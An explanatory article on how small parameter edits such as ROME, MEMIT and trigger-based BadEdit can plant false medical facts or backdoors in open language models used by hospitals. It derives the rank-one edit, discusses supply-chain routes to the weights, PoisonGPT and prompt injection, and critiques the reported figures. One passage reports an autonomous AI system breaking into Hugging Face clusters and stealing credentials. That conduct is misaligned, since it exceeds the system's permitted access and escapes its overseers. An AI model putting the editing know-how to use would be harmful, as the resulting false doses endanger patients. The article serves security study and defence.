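# Small parameter edits that make medical language models give harmful advice, and the defences against them

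## Who can change a medical language model's parameters, and what could they gain?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. What it learned in training, from grammar to drug doses, is stored in a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Hospitals have begun to use these models to draft records, suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments, and many run a copy on their own machines. Someone with write access to that copy can change its weights so that it states a chosen medical falsehood but answers most other questions as before. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planting false biomedical facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights.

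### How weights turn text into an answer

These models are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (here a list of a few thousand numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, about thirty in models the size of those Han and colleagues attacked.

Each block has two parts. The attention layer updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens. In the unfinished sentence "Insulin is a common medication that treats", the vector at "treats" gains information about insulin. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, which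 then goes to the next block.

After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the insulin sentence from Han and colleagues, an unaltered model should favour "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) over "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar). The program picks a token, appends it and runs the whole stack again for the next one. The link between insulin and high blood sugar exists only as the result of a great many multiplications, and the file contains no table of drug facts for an inspector to read. Researchers have nonetheless traced much factual recall to the MLP layers, and Han and colleagues change the second matrix of a single MLP layer.

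Training sets the weights. The developer's software runs the model over trillions of tokens, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Fine-tuning resumes this process on a finished model with far fewer examples, such as medical questions and answers. Meditron-7B, one of the models Han and colleagues attacked, is Meta's Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on medical text.

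Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter instead. They keep a weight matrix *W* fixed and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* with eight columns and an *A* with eight rows hold 65,536 in total. People can share the adapter as a small separate file, and loading it changes the model's behaviour just as editing *W* would.

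Ordinary use does not change a medical language model's weights. If a doctor corrects the model in conversation, the correction only adds to the text of that conversation, and the next doctor uses a model with the same weights.

### Why hospitals hold the weights themselves

Customers of the best-known commercial models send text to a company's servers and get text back, without ever handling the weights. A hospital that uses such a model hands patient data to an outside firm that may store it. For this reason, Han and colleagues expected most medical models to be built on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run.

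Chinese hospitals quickly adopted the open model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released in January 2025. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and by late June had counted 58 deployments in 48 of them. Hospitals described 37 of these as private installations and gave no such detail for the other 21. The stated uses included diagnosis for 35 deployments and treatment or medication advice for 23. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, looked at the first two months after the release and found that every hospital that stated its method ran the model locally. They attributed this partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of anonymising patient records. Some of these hospitals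 ran the full version with 671 billion parameters, while the models Han and colleagues tested all had under 10 billion.

Both counts come from the hospitals' own announcements, which show little about how often clinicians rely on the systems. Local hosting also occurs outside China. *User Experience with On-Premise Large Language Models in a German University Medicine* (Gruenig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff about a locally hosted model and gives data privacy as a reason for hosting it locally.

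Local hosting keeps patient data in the building. It also leaves the hospital responsible for a file that, in most cases, somebody else made.

### Where write access arises along the supply chain

Han and colleagues describe the usual route, in which a group downloads a model from a central repository, fine-tunes it locally, and uploads the result for others to use. The largest such repository, or hub, is run by the company Hugging Face. Several parties can change the weights along the way.

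1. The original developer's staff can alter the weights before anyone outside has a copy to compare them with.
2. At the hub, members of the developer's account can upload a new version. So can a thief with their login, and potentially an intruder in the hub's own systems.
3. A laboratory or vendor that makes a medical version has rewritten the weights for a legitimate reason. A difference between its file and the original therefore proves nothing by itself.
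4. People who supply adapters, or compressed copies that fit on smaller machines, also decide what numbers the hospital ends up running.
5. Inside the hospital, write access belongs to the engineers and contractors who install the model and to anyone who administers the storage. An intruder might also change the weights in the memory of the running machine and leave the file alone.

If the hospital then shares its own fine-tuned version, the next user inherits whatever happened at all of these points.

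An edit to a base model could reach the most people. Han and colleagues argue that a falsehood planted in a base model carries over into the chat models that others fine-tune from it, but their main text doesn't measure how much of an edit survives that training. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which hidden behaviours persisted through standard safety training. This makes it plausible that an edit would survive too, but doesn't prove it, because the Anthropic researchers trained those behaviours into the model rather than overwriting one matrix.

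An attacker who has none of this access can still edit a private copy of an open model and get people to download it. Huynh and Hardouin tried this in 2023 in *PoisonGPT*. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the technique the medical attack builds on, and uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The page warned visitors, according to the AI Incident Database, that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the pair went public.

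The episode is only modest evidence. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. They reported that accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed by only 0.1% between the original and edited models, but ToxiGen tests for hateful language and was very unlikely to detect a mistake about the moon landing. They did show that the editing took a few lines of code and that the hub accepted the edited model.

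Downloading a model by its correct name doesn't guarantee that the file comes from the original owner. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how a stranger can re-register an abandoned account name and recreate the old path to a model. Software that fetches the model by name alone then downloads the stranger's file.

### What the attacker is after

Han and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify one MLP layer and wants to change the model's answers on a chosen subject while affecting as little else as possible. A narrow change is easier to hide, because a model that became worse at everything would fail a hospital's acceptance tests.

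Their main example of a motive is a pharmaceutical company's wish to have its drug recommended to doctors. They illustrate this with an altered model that lists beta-blockers as the only primary treatment for high blood pressure, against medical guidelines. Most beta-blockers are sold as cheap generics, so promoting them would bring little profit, but the same kind of edit could promote a patented drug. Nobody would obviously profit from two other examples. In one, the model gives the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) as twice the actual limit of 4,000 mg, which puts patients at risk of liver damage. In the other, it calls aspirin safe for all children, despite the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness.

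Those two make more sense as sabotage. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list motives of this kind, including ideology, harming a particular group of patients and damaging a rival health system, alongside personal gain. They were writing about corrupted training data, but these motives don't depend on how the falsehood got into the weights. All of this is reasoning about incentives, and neither group presents evidence that a drug company or anyone else has planned such an attack.

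How much an attacker gains depends on who or what checks the model's output before it affects a patient. Han and colleagues consider three settings. The simplest is direct chat, where a doctor asks which medication suits a patient and reads the reply. Users who know that language models make things up may check other sources before acting.

The second setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database, such as one of clinical guidelines, and the model writes its answer from the results. Han and colleagues warn that an altered model could still steer the user to the wrong information even when the search returns the correct text. They also warn that a clinician short of time may miss a subtle departure from the guideline, especially because the answer appears to rest on a source.

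The third setting is agents, systems in which the model carries out a task in several steps and uses other software. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that writes instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medication for a clinician to approve. False information about a dose could enter at an early step and reach the clinician much later, as one line in a finished document. Han and colleagues think attacks would be hardest to recognise in agents. Both this claim and their warning about retrieval are judgements, because the experiments in their main text put prompts and questions directly to the model.

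### Parameter edits, data poisoning and prompt injection

Two other attacks can produce the same bad advice, but they differ from a parameter edit in what the attacker must control and how long the effect lasts.

Prompt injection requires the least access, because the attacker only has to get text in front of the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension that adds hidden instructions to a patient's question. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues drew unsafe recommendations from three lightweight commercial models in 102 of 108 simulated dialogues (94.4%). In 75 of the 108, the manipulated advice persisted two turns later. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation is unaffected unless the hidden text is in something the system reads each time,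 such as a clinical note imported from outside.

To poison training data, an attacker must control some of the text or images that someone else will use to train a model. Abtahi and colleagues assume the attacker is a radiology technician or research coordinator who has no access to the model or the training machines but enters false examples during normal work. They conclude from their review of 41 security studies that 100 to 500 such examples can be enough. The attacker must then wait for other people to train the model, and cannot be sure what it will learn. If the attack works, the falsehood stays in the weights until someone retrains or replaces the model.

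A parameter edit skips the wait. The attacker needs the weights and a way to get the altered version into use, and has no need to influence anyone's data. They can question the edited model before releasing it and try again if the answer comes out wrong. From then on the false association is present in every conversation with every user, with nothing suspicious in the prompt, until someone replaces the file. (If the attacker changed only the running machine's memory, reloading a clean file is enough.)

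Fine-tuning on harmful examples blurs this division. Han and colleagues treat it as a form of data poisoning when they compare it with their own method, and the training is similar in both cases. But a person who runs the fine-tuning already has write access to the model, while a technician who slips false records into a dataset does not. For a hospital deciding whom to guard against, it seems more useful to classify attackers by whether they have write access.

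### Whether it has happened

Han and colleagues name no real case of a deliberately altered clinical model, and Goh and colleagues name none in their account of model poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026), however, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into several of the model hub's internal clusters and stolen credentials. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but did not specify whether the stolen credentials would have allowed it.

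The lack of a known clinical case is weak reassurance, because harmful advice caused by a successful edit would look like an ordinary mistake to a doctor. Tracing that mistake to the weights would require knowing which file the hospital had installed. For 32 of the 58 deployments that Jiang and colleagues counted, the hospital had not disclosed even the version of DeepSeek.

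## How does changing one matrix change a medical fact?

The medical attack edits its one matrix with ROME, a technique that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to study where language models store facts. ROME treats the matrix as a memory that takes in a vector representing a subject, such as insulin, and outputs a vector carrying what the model has learned about that subject. The attacker changes the matrix so that the same input gives a different output.

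### MLP layers as key-value memories

Write *h* for a token's vector, *W*₁ and *W* for the two matrices of an MLP layer, and σ for the non-linear function between them. The layer then computes

k = σ(W₁h), v = Wk

The vector *k* is the key and *v* is the value. The key is typically four times as long as *h*, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-J, *h* has 4,096 entries and *k* has 16,384. The value is a sum of the columns of *W*, weighted by the entries of the key.

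In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what makes individual entries of the key large. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 key entries in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students who read the passages found a repeated pattern for all 160 entries. Passages for entries in the lower layers often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while those for the upper layers more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

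Their evidence about values is weaker. They turned each column of the second matrix into a prediction of the next token, and compared it with the token that actually followed the passage that best activated the matching key entry. In the upper layers the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected from chance, but in the ten lowest layers agreement was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of entries at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every column. A single column therefore seems unlikely to hold the fact about insulin.

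Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the whole vector *k* as the key and the whole vector *v* as the value. They used a method called causal tracing to find where to edit. They started with 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. For example, it completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then reran each prompt with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

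In a third run, Meng and colleagues kept the noise but restored the original outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at one token. Restoring middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention layers there raised it by only 1.6 points. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention layers later copy the result to the end of the sentence.

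### The three steps of an edit

Suppose the attacker wants the sentence "Insulin is a common medication that treats" to end in "hypoglycemia".

Meng and colleagues first find the key by running text through the model and recording the vector that enters the second matrix of the chosen layer at the last token of "insulin". Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the words before "insulin" can affect the key. They therefore average the key over a few dozen texts that place short random openings before the subject. Without the openings, their overall score for GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

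The attacker next finds the value. With the weights fixed, they adjust only the vector that the matrix outputs at that token, in repeated small steps that make "hypoglycemia" more likely at the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues allow at most 20 of these steps. They also penalise changes in how the model completes "Insulin is a", because the same key serves every question about insulin, and a poorly chosen value could erase the fact that insulin is a drug. The objective that Han and colleagues print has no such penalty and only maximises the likelihood of the false completion.

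Finally, the attacker uses a formula to calculate a new matrix that turns the key into the new value. Only the search for the value uses gradient descent, so Han and colleagues can describe their attack as both gradient-based and a closed-form update. An edit needs no training set beyond the one statement, and Meng and colleagues made one on GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on one graphics card.

### Deriving the new matrix

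Many matrices would turn *k* into the attacker's chosen value, *v_adv*. ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least.

Let the columns of a matrix *K* be the keys that the layer receives in ordinary text, and let the columns of *V* be the values that should come out. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made *W* the best least-squares fit, meaning the matrix with the smallest total squared error in WK ≈ V. A matrix with this property satisfies

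W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The new matrix *W*′ should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must give *v_adv* for the key *k* exactly:

minimise ½‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v_adv.

The standard way to handle the exact condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ as long as *v_adv*. Setting the derivative of ½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k − v_adv) with respect to *W*′ to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

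Now subtract the equation for the old matrix and write *C* for KKᵀ:

(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ.

If *C* has an inverse, multiplying both sides by it on the right gives W′ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, because *C* is symmetric. To find Λ, put this into the condition W′k = v_adv, which becomes Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = v_adv. Since (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, Λ is the difference v_adv − Wk divided by that number. The result is

W′ − W = (v_adv − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

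The column vector v_adv − Wk is the gap between the output the attacker wants and the output the model gives now. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much the edit changes the output for each key. A column times a row is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. For any other key *x*, the output changes by the gap multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). This ratio is 1 for the insulin key and 0 for a key whose output the edit doesn't change.

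The formula doesn't depend on the assumption about training. Minimising ‖(W′ − W)K‖², the total squared change in the layer's existing outputs, gives the same answer whether or not the matrix stores facts.

### A mistake in the printed definition of *C*

Han and colleagues print the same formula but define *C* as kkᵀ, using only the key they want to edit. This can't be right, because every column of kkᵀ is a multiple of *k*, so the matrix has rank one, and a rank-one matrix with thousands of rows has no inverse. The optimisation problem above the formula also leaves out the old keys. It only minimises the distance between Wk and *v_adv*, and infinitely many matrices reduce that distance to zero. Both flaws were already in their preprint, *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023).

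In the ROME paper, *C* is KKᵀ, where *K* contains many keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys recorded while the model reads Wikipedia articles. For GPT-J, *C* can have an inverse only if the sample contains at least 16,384 linearly independent keys, so 100,000 leaves a comfortable margin. *C* can be computed as either a sum or an average over the keys, because any constant factor in it cancels out.

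The error is probably a slip in notation, since Han and colleagues report edits that worked and cite ROME for the formula. Their software may instead have used a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The formula would then give the same result as setting *C* to the identity matrix. The edit would still change the intended fact, but it would do nothing to protect the keys that ordinary text uses most.

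### A worked example with two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and *W* has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The key for insulin is *k* = (1, 0). *W* turns it into the value (2, 0), which in this example leads to "hyperglycemia". The attacker wants *v_adv* = (0, 3), which leads to "hypoglycemia". Let *C* be the identity matrix, as it would be if the sample of ordinary text contained only the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), once each.

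The gap is (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3). Since C⁻¹k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, the change to the matrix has the rows (−2, 0) and (3, 0). The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1).

| Key | What it could stand for | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Insulin | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 0.1) | Insulin after different opening words | (2, 0.1) | (0, 3.1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | A related diabetes drug | (1.2, 0.8) | (0, 2.6) |
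| (0, 1) | An unrelated drug | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The edit also affects paraphrases because their keys are almost the same. If two sentences both begin with "Insulin" and differ only afterwards, the keys are identical. If different words come first, the key shifts a little, and so does the output. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) provides some direct evidence for this. In a small model trained on artificial facts, prompts that led to the same entity had similar keys and values, while a different fact had a clearly separate pair.

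The edit also changes the output for the related drug, because its key overlaps with insulin's. That output picks up 0.6 of the change and now resembles the false one. A question about where the body makes insulin also produces the key (1, 0), so it gets the new value and may also be answered wrongly. The penalty in ROME's search for the value is meant to limit this kind of damage.

Meng and colleagues tested whether editing GPT-J changed its answers about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same. Across 2,000 test edits, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one in 83.0% of cases before the edits and 78.9% afterwards. They also saw damage to the edited subject. After they edited GPT-2 XL to credit Microsoft with a Sega video game, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

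A better estimate of *C* can protect common keys. Suppose the sample also contains the related drug's key, (0.6, 0.8), nine times. With *C* recalculated, the edit still changes insulin's output to (0, 3), but the related drug's output moves only from (1.2, 0.8) to about (1.0, 1.1). However, the output for the unrelated drug, which appears once in the sample, moves from (0, 1) to about (1.3, −0.9). Real keys have thousands of entries, so an edit has far more room to avoid the common ones, but a drug that Wikipedia rarely mentions will probably get less protection than a well-known one.

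### Does the edited matrix hold the fact?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit is not good evidence that the fact was in the edited layer. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J one by one, then used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME's users normally edit, but the edits still worked. On a scale where 100% means the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability, the average score was 99% at the usual layer and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

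At the usual layer, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13 with editing success), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

An edit can override a fact stored elsewhere in the model, because ROME's derivation needs only a matrix that the subject's vector passes through and a later part of the model that responds to that matrix's output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) even applies ROME's steps to matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know where the model stores the dose of acetaminophen, and an investigator can't assume that the tampering is in the layer where tracing locates that fact.

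The memory view may also fit some models better than others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the expected pattern, with large effects in early MLP layers. In models built on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, early attention layers contributed more. In one experiment, however, cutting off these attention layers barely reduced the effect. The researchers attributed this to the experiment's method and got clearer results when they blocked the layers' output completely.

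The DeepSeek model in their main results is a small one built on Qwen, so those results are weak evidence about the full DeepSeek models that some Chinese hospitals run. They also traced facts without trying to edit them, and Hase and colleagues' result makes it risky to infer from tracing alone that Qwen models resist MLP edits.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue against calling what these edits change "knowledge". They edited GPT-2 XL to say that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer instead of a dentist. The model gave the false answer for "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". After another edit made the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The same method could change grammar, making "the authors" take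 a singular verb while other subjects stayed correct. They conclude that MLP layers hold patterns of word use, and that the view of these layers as a memory for facts is at best an oversimplification.

Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that edits work in only one direction. The failure with synonyms also fits how the key works, since "tooth pain" has different tokens and so produces a different key. Meng and colleagues kept the subject's exact name in their paraphrase tests, so the score of 99.1% on GPT-J is weak evidence about synonyms.

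Drugs usually have several names, so an edit to "acetaminophen" might not affect "paracetamol" or a brand name. An attacker who wanted to affect every name might need a separate edit for each.

The memory view still has support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the research on probing and editing as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where language models store facts. That can be true even if an edit to one layer works by overriding facts held in others. The practical risk for a hospital is the same under either account, because the patient receives the model's answer and cannot tell which layer it came from.

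### What the 1.1% figure counts

The edited matrix holds 1.1% of GPT-J's parameters. It has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67.1 million entries, and the whole model has about 6.05 billion parameters.

The 1.1% figure is right for GPT-J but not for the other three models that Han and colleagues attacked, where the edited matrix holds about 0.7% of the parameters. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix is 4,096 by 14,336, or 58.7 million of the model's 8.03 billion parameters. The share is about the same in Llama-2-7B and in Meditron-7B, which has the same design. Llama models have two matrices in place of GPT-J's first, and the edit changes the last matrix in both designs. The 1.1% figure first appeared in the 2023 preprint, which focused on GPT-J, and the journal version kept it despite covering all four models.

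The whole change in GPT-J can be specified with 20,480 numbers, one column of 4,096 and one row of 16,384. That is equal to about 0.0003% of the model's parameter count, and at two bytes per number it would take up about 41 kilobytes. The change has the same form as a rank-one LoRA adapter, but the attacker calculates it from a formula instead of training it.

Both numbers correctly describe the same edit. The column and row are enough to specify it, but adding their product to the matrix changes almost every entry. Neither number measures how much the model's answers change. The same kind of edit to a larger model would give a smaller percentage, but the false dose would be no less dangerous.

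### Variants of the method

ROME edits one fact at a time, which limits an attacker who has to cover several drug names. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues removed this limit later in 2022 with *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (MEMIT). MEMIT collects the keys and desired values for many facts and solves for all of them together, so a user can insert thousands of facts at once. It balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones, instead of requiring each new pair to fit exactly, and it spreads the change over several layers. The edit to a matrix generally has a rank above one, because each new fact can add its own column and row.

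AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to limit damage to unrelated facts. It restricts the change to directions that the keys for the knowledge to be kept barely use. In the two-dimensional example, the change can preserve the output for the related drug's key (0.6, 0.8) by using the row (1, −0.75), which gives 0 when multiplied by that key and 1 when multiplied by insulin's. The new matrix then has the rows (0, 1.5) and (3, −1.25). It gives (0, 3) for insulin and still gives (1.2, 0.8) for the related drug. The output for the key (0, 1) does change, because in two dimensions no edit to insulin's output can preserve the outputs for both other keys. A large model has many more directions to choose from, but AlphaEdit's protection is still approximate and covers only the knowledge that its sample of keys represents.

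BadEdit (Li et al., 2024) ties an edit to a trigger, such as a rare word. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the prompt contains the trigger and its normal answer otherwise. A hospital could ask about the affected drug many times and see nothing wrong if its questions never included the trigger. The method suits an attacker who can influence what users type or what documents the system reads, but it would be of little use to someone who wants every doctor to see the same false claim.

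### Editing to correct medical facts

People developed these methods largely to repair models. Medical guidelines change, and retraining a model to update one recommendation is expensive. Xu and colleagues presented MedLaSA for this purpose in *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024). It uses causal tracing to estimate how strongly each layer is involved in a medical fact, then adds small adapters to the layers and scales each adapter according to its layer's estimated involvement. They designed it to correct both the fact and the model's explanation of it while leaving unrelated medical knowledge intact.

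An attacker wants a planted falsehood to have almost the same properties as a good correction. Both should carry over to paraphrases, leave other answers unchanged and last until someone replaces the model. The method works equally well with a true or a false target, because the formula does not depend on whether *v_adv* leads to a correct dose. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that direct editing could add malicious misinformation to a model, and advised against relying on language models for facts in critical settings.

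## How well does the attack work on medical models, and do the figures hold up?

Han and colleagues tested that warning with medical facts, and their results support only part of what they claim. An edit almost always changes how the model completes the sentence the attacker chose, but the evidence that the falsehood spreads to other questions is weaker. The rest of the model looks intact on broad tests, though the edit probably damages answers to questions closely related to the edited drug or disease.

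### The facts, the check and the models

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, write most of their test material. It covers 1,025 facts on 928 biomedical topics, with five test prompts per fact (5,125 in total). Each entry has an incomplete sentence, a true ending and a false one. One entry in the earlier preprint has the sentence "Ramipril is used to treat", with "hypertension" (high blood pressure) as the true ending and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) as the false one. The entry also has three rewordings of the sentence, and further prompts that test for side effects and wider consequences.

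A doctor with 12 years of experience checked whether 50 entries matched the intended false statement and judged 47 consistent, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. With a sample this small, the true share of flawed entries could be from about 2% to 16%, which is tolerable because the effects in the paper are much larger.

It is less clear which set of entries the doctor read. The 2023 preprint by Han and colleagues reports the same counts for an older set of 1,038 facts, which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote. The journal received the manuscript on 12 May 2024, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the newer set must date from the revision. Either the doctor repeated the check and got identical results, or the article reports the earlier check of the older set. The preprint also credits Daniel Truhn, one of its authors, with the "reader tests", so the check was probably not independent.

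The four models were GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B. Despite the paper's title, only Meditron is a specialised medical model. GPT-J's training data, however, included a large amount of text from PubMed, the database of biomedical research.

### What the scores measure

Han and colleagues compare attacks on four measures, all of which count matching tokens.

- Attack success is the share of tokens in the false answer that the edited model reproduces when it gets the original sentence.
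- Paraphrase success is the same share when the model gets a reworded sentence.
- Portability is the same share for questions whose answers depend on the planted fact. If the daily limit for acetaminophen has become 8,000 mg, for example, a model with high portability should allow sixteen 500 mg tablets a day instead of eight.
- Locality is the share of tokens that stay as they should on questions outside the edit's target. High locality makes an edit harder to notice.

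The rank-one edit beat fine-tuning on all four. Han and colleagues fine-tuned on the false statements in two ways. One trained the MLP weights in a single layer and stopped early to avoid overfitting, and the other trained the attention weights as well. They also found that the same kind of edit weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests.

In the preprint, Han and colleagues report that attack success on GPT-J, using the older set of facts, rose from 2.4% before the edits to 99.7% afterwards, and paraphrase success rose from 3.9% to 95.0%. They also attacked three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Paraphrase success was 90.1% on the smallest, which has 345 million parameters, so the larger models in this range were no harder to attack.

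However, the preprint defined success more loosely than the journal article. It counted an attack as successful if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. An attack would succeed if the false answer had a probability of 2% and the true answer 1%, even if the model was most likely to write something else.

### What the edited models wrote

To see whether a falsehood spread, Han and colleagues asked the edited models to write freely about other aspects of the same drug or disease. They then used BERT, a smaller language model that turns text into vectors, to measure how similar each passage was to the false statement. On GPT-J, 79.8% of the passages were more similar to it than the unedited model's passage was. If the edits had only changed the wording at random, about half would have been more similar, so the effect is real but smaller than 79.8% suggests. The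 journal article reports a *p*-value of 2.59 × 10⁻²⁴¹ for the rise in similarity, which rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the rise.

A similarity score also doesn't measure whether a passage makes medical sense, and the printed examples are mixed. After an edit that linked insulin to hypoglycemia, GPT-J made the clear, fluent and dangerous claim that insulin is mainly used to prevent hypoglycemia. Another edit attributed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which ticks spread, to mosquitoes. GPT-J then described mosquito bites as the main sign of the disease and went on to discuss the winter weather in Colorado. In the journal article's acetaminophen example, the altered model gives 8,000 mg as the daily limit but also calls it the threshold for liver damage, and adds that the limit applies to "the eight-pack of the drug".

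Han and colleagues conclude that an edited model can reason about the false fact. Their examples support only the weaker claim that the model repeats the false link in new sentences. Some of the rambling in its output may come from GPT-J itself, a 2021 model that was not trained as a chat assistant.

They also tested whether a planted falsehood lasted through a conversation. They asked unrelated questions, then repeated the original prompt, and the model still gave the false answer. This is expected, because the edit is in the weights, which don't change during a conversation.

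### The licensing exam

For Llama-3-8B, Han and colleagues added a test based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take to qualify for practice in the US. They removed questions that need calculation and created 1,048 false statements related to the rest. Both the original and edited models always picked their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain differences between their answers. The edited model gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time, or on roughly 377 questions if there was one for each statement.

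When the edit changed an answer, it could have made a right answer wrong, replaced one wrong answer with another, or corrected a mistake. If the original model got 60% of the questions right, changing 36% of its answers could leave its accuracy anywhere from 24% to 96%. The main text doesn't give either model's accuracy, so it doesn't show how much harm the edit did.

The researchers also included no control in which they planted a harmless statement about the same topic. Such an edit might also have changed some answers, simply by disturbing the model. For almost two-thirds of the questions, the planted falsehood did not change the answer. Some of the statements may have been related to the question without determining the answer.

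### How teacher forcing inflates editing scores

Researchers often score an edited model using teacher forcing, which users never encounter. The test program feeds the model the target answer one token at a time and checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next token. If the prediction is wrong, the program replaces it with the correct token before moving on.

Suppose the planted answer is "hypoglycemia", which the model's vocabulary splits into "hypo", "glyc" and "emia". The edit fails, so the model predicts "hyper" as the first token. The program marks this as wrong but feeds in "hypo" anyway. The model then predicts "glyc" and "emia", because almost nothing else could follow. It gets two of the three tokens right and scores 67%, although a real user would have read the true answer, "hyperglycemia".

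Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other shortcuts matter. They collected questions that models had answered wrongly, edited the models to insert the right answers, and scored the results in two ways. Under the usual research scoring, editing methods succeed about 96% of the time. When Llama-2-7b-chat wrote freely and another language model judged the answers, the average success rate over six methods was 38.5%.

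That average is a poor guide to the medical attack, because two of the six methods almost completely failed or came close to it. ROME did much better. Its success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 98.7% to 69.1% on Llama-3-8B. (They used a corrected version of ROME that treats the key more consistently.)

Yang and colleagues also changed the scoring one step at a time for 3,000 of the questions. These are the results for ROME on Llama-3-8B:

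| How they tested the edited model | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, counting matching tokens | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Free writing cut to the target's length, counting matching tokens | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Free writing cut to the target's length, with a model as judge | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Free writing to its natural end, with a model as judge | 47.8% | 55.6% |

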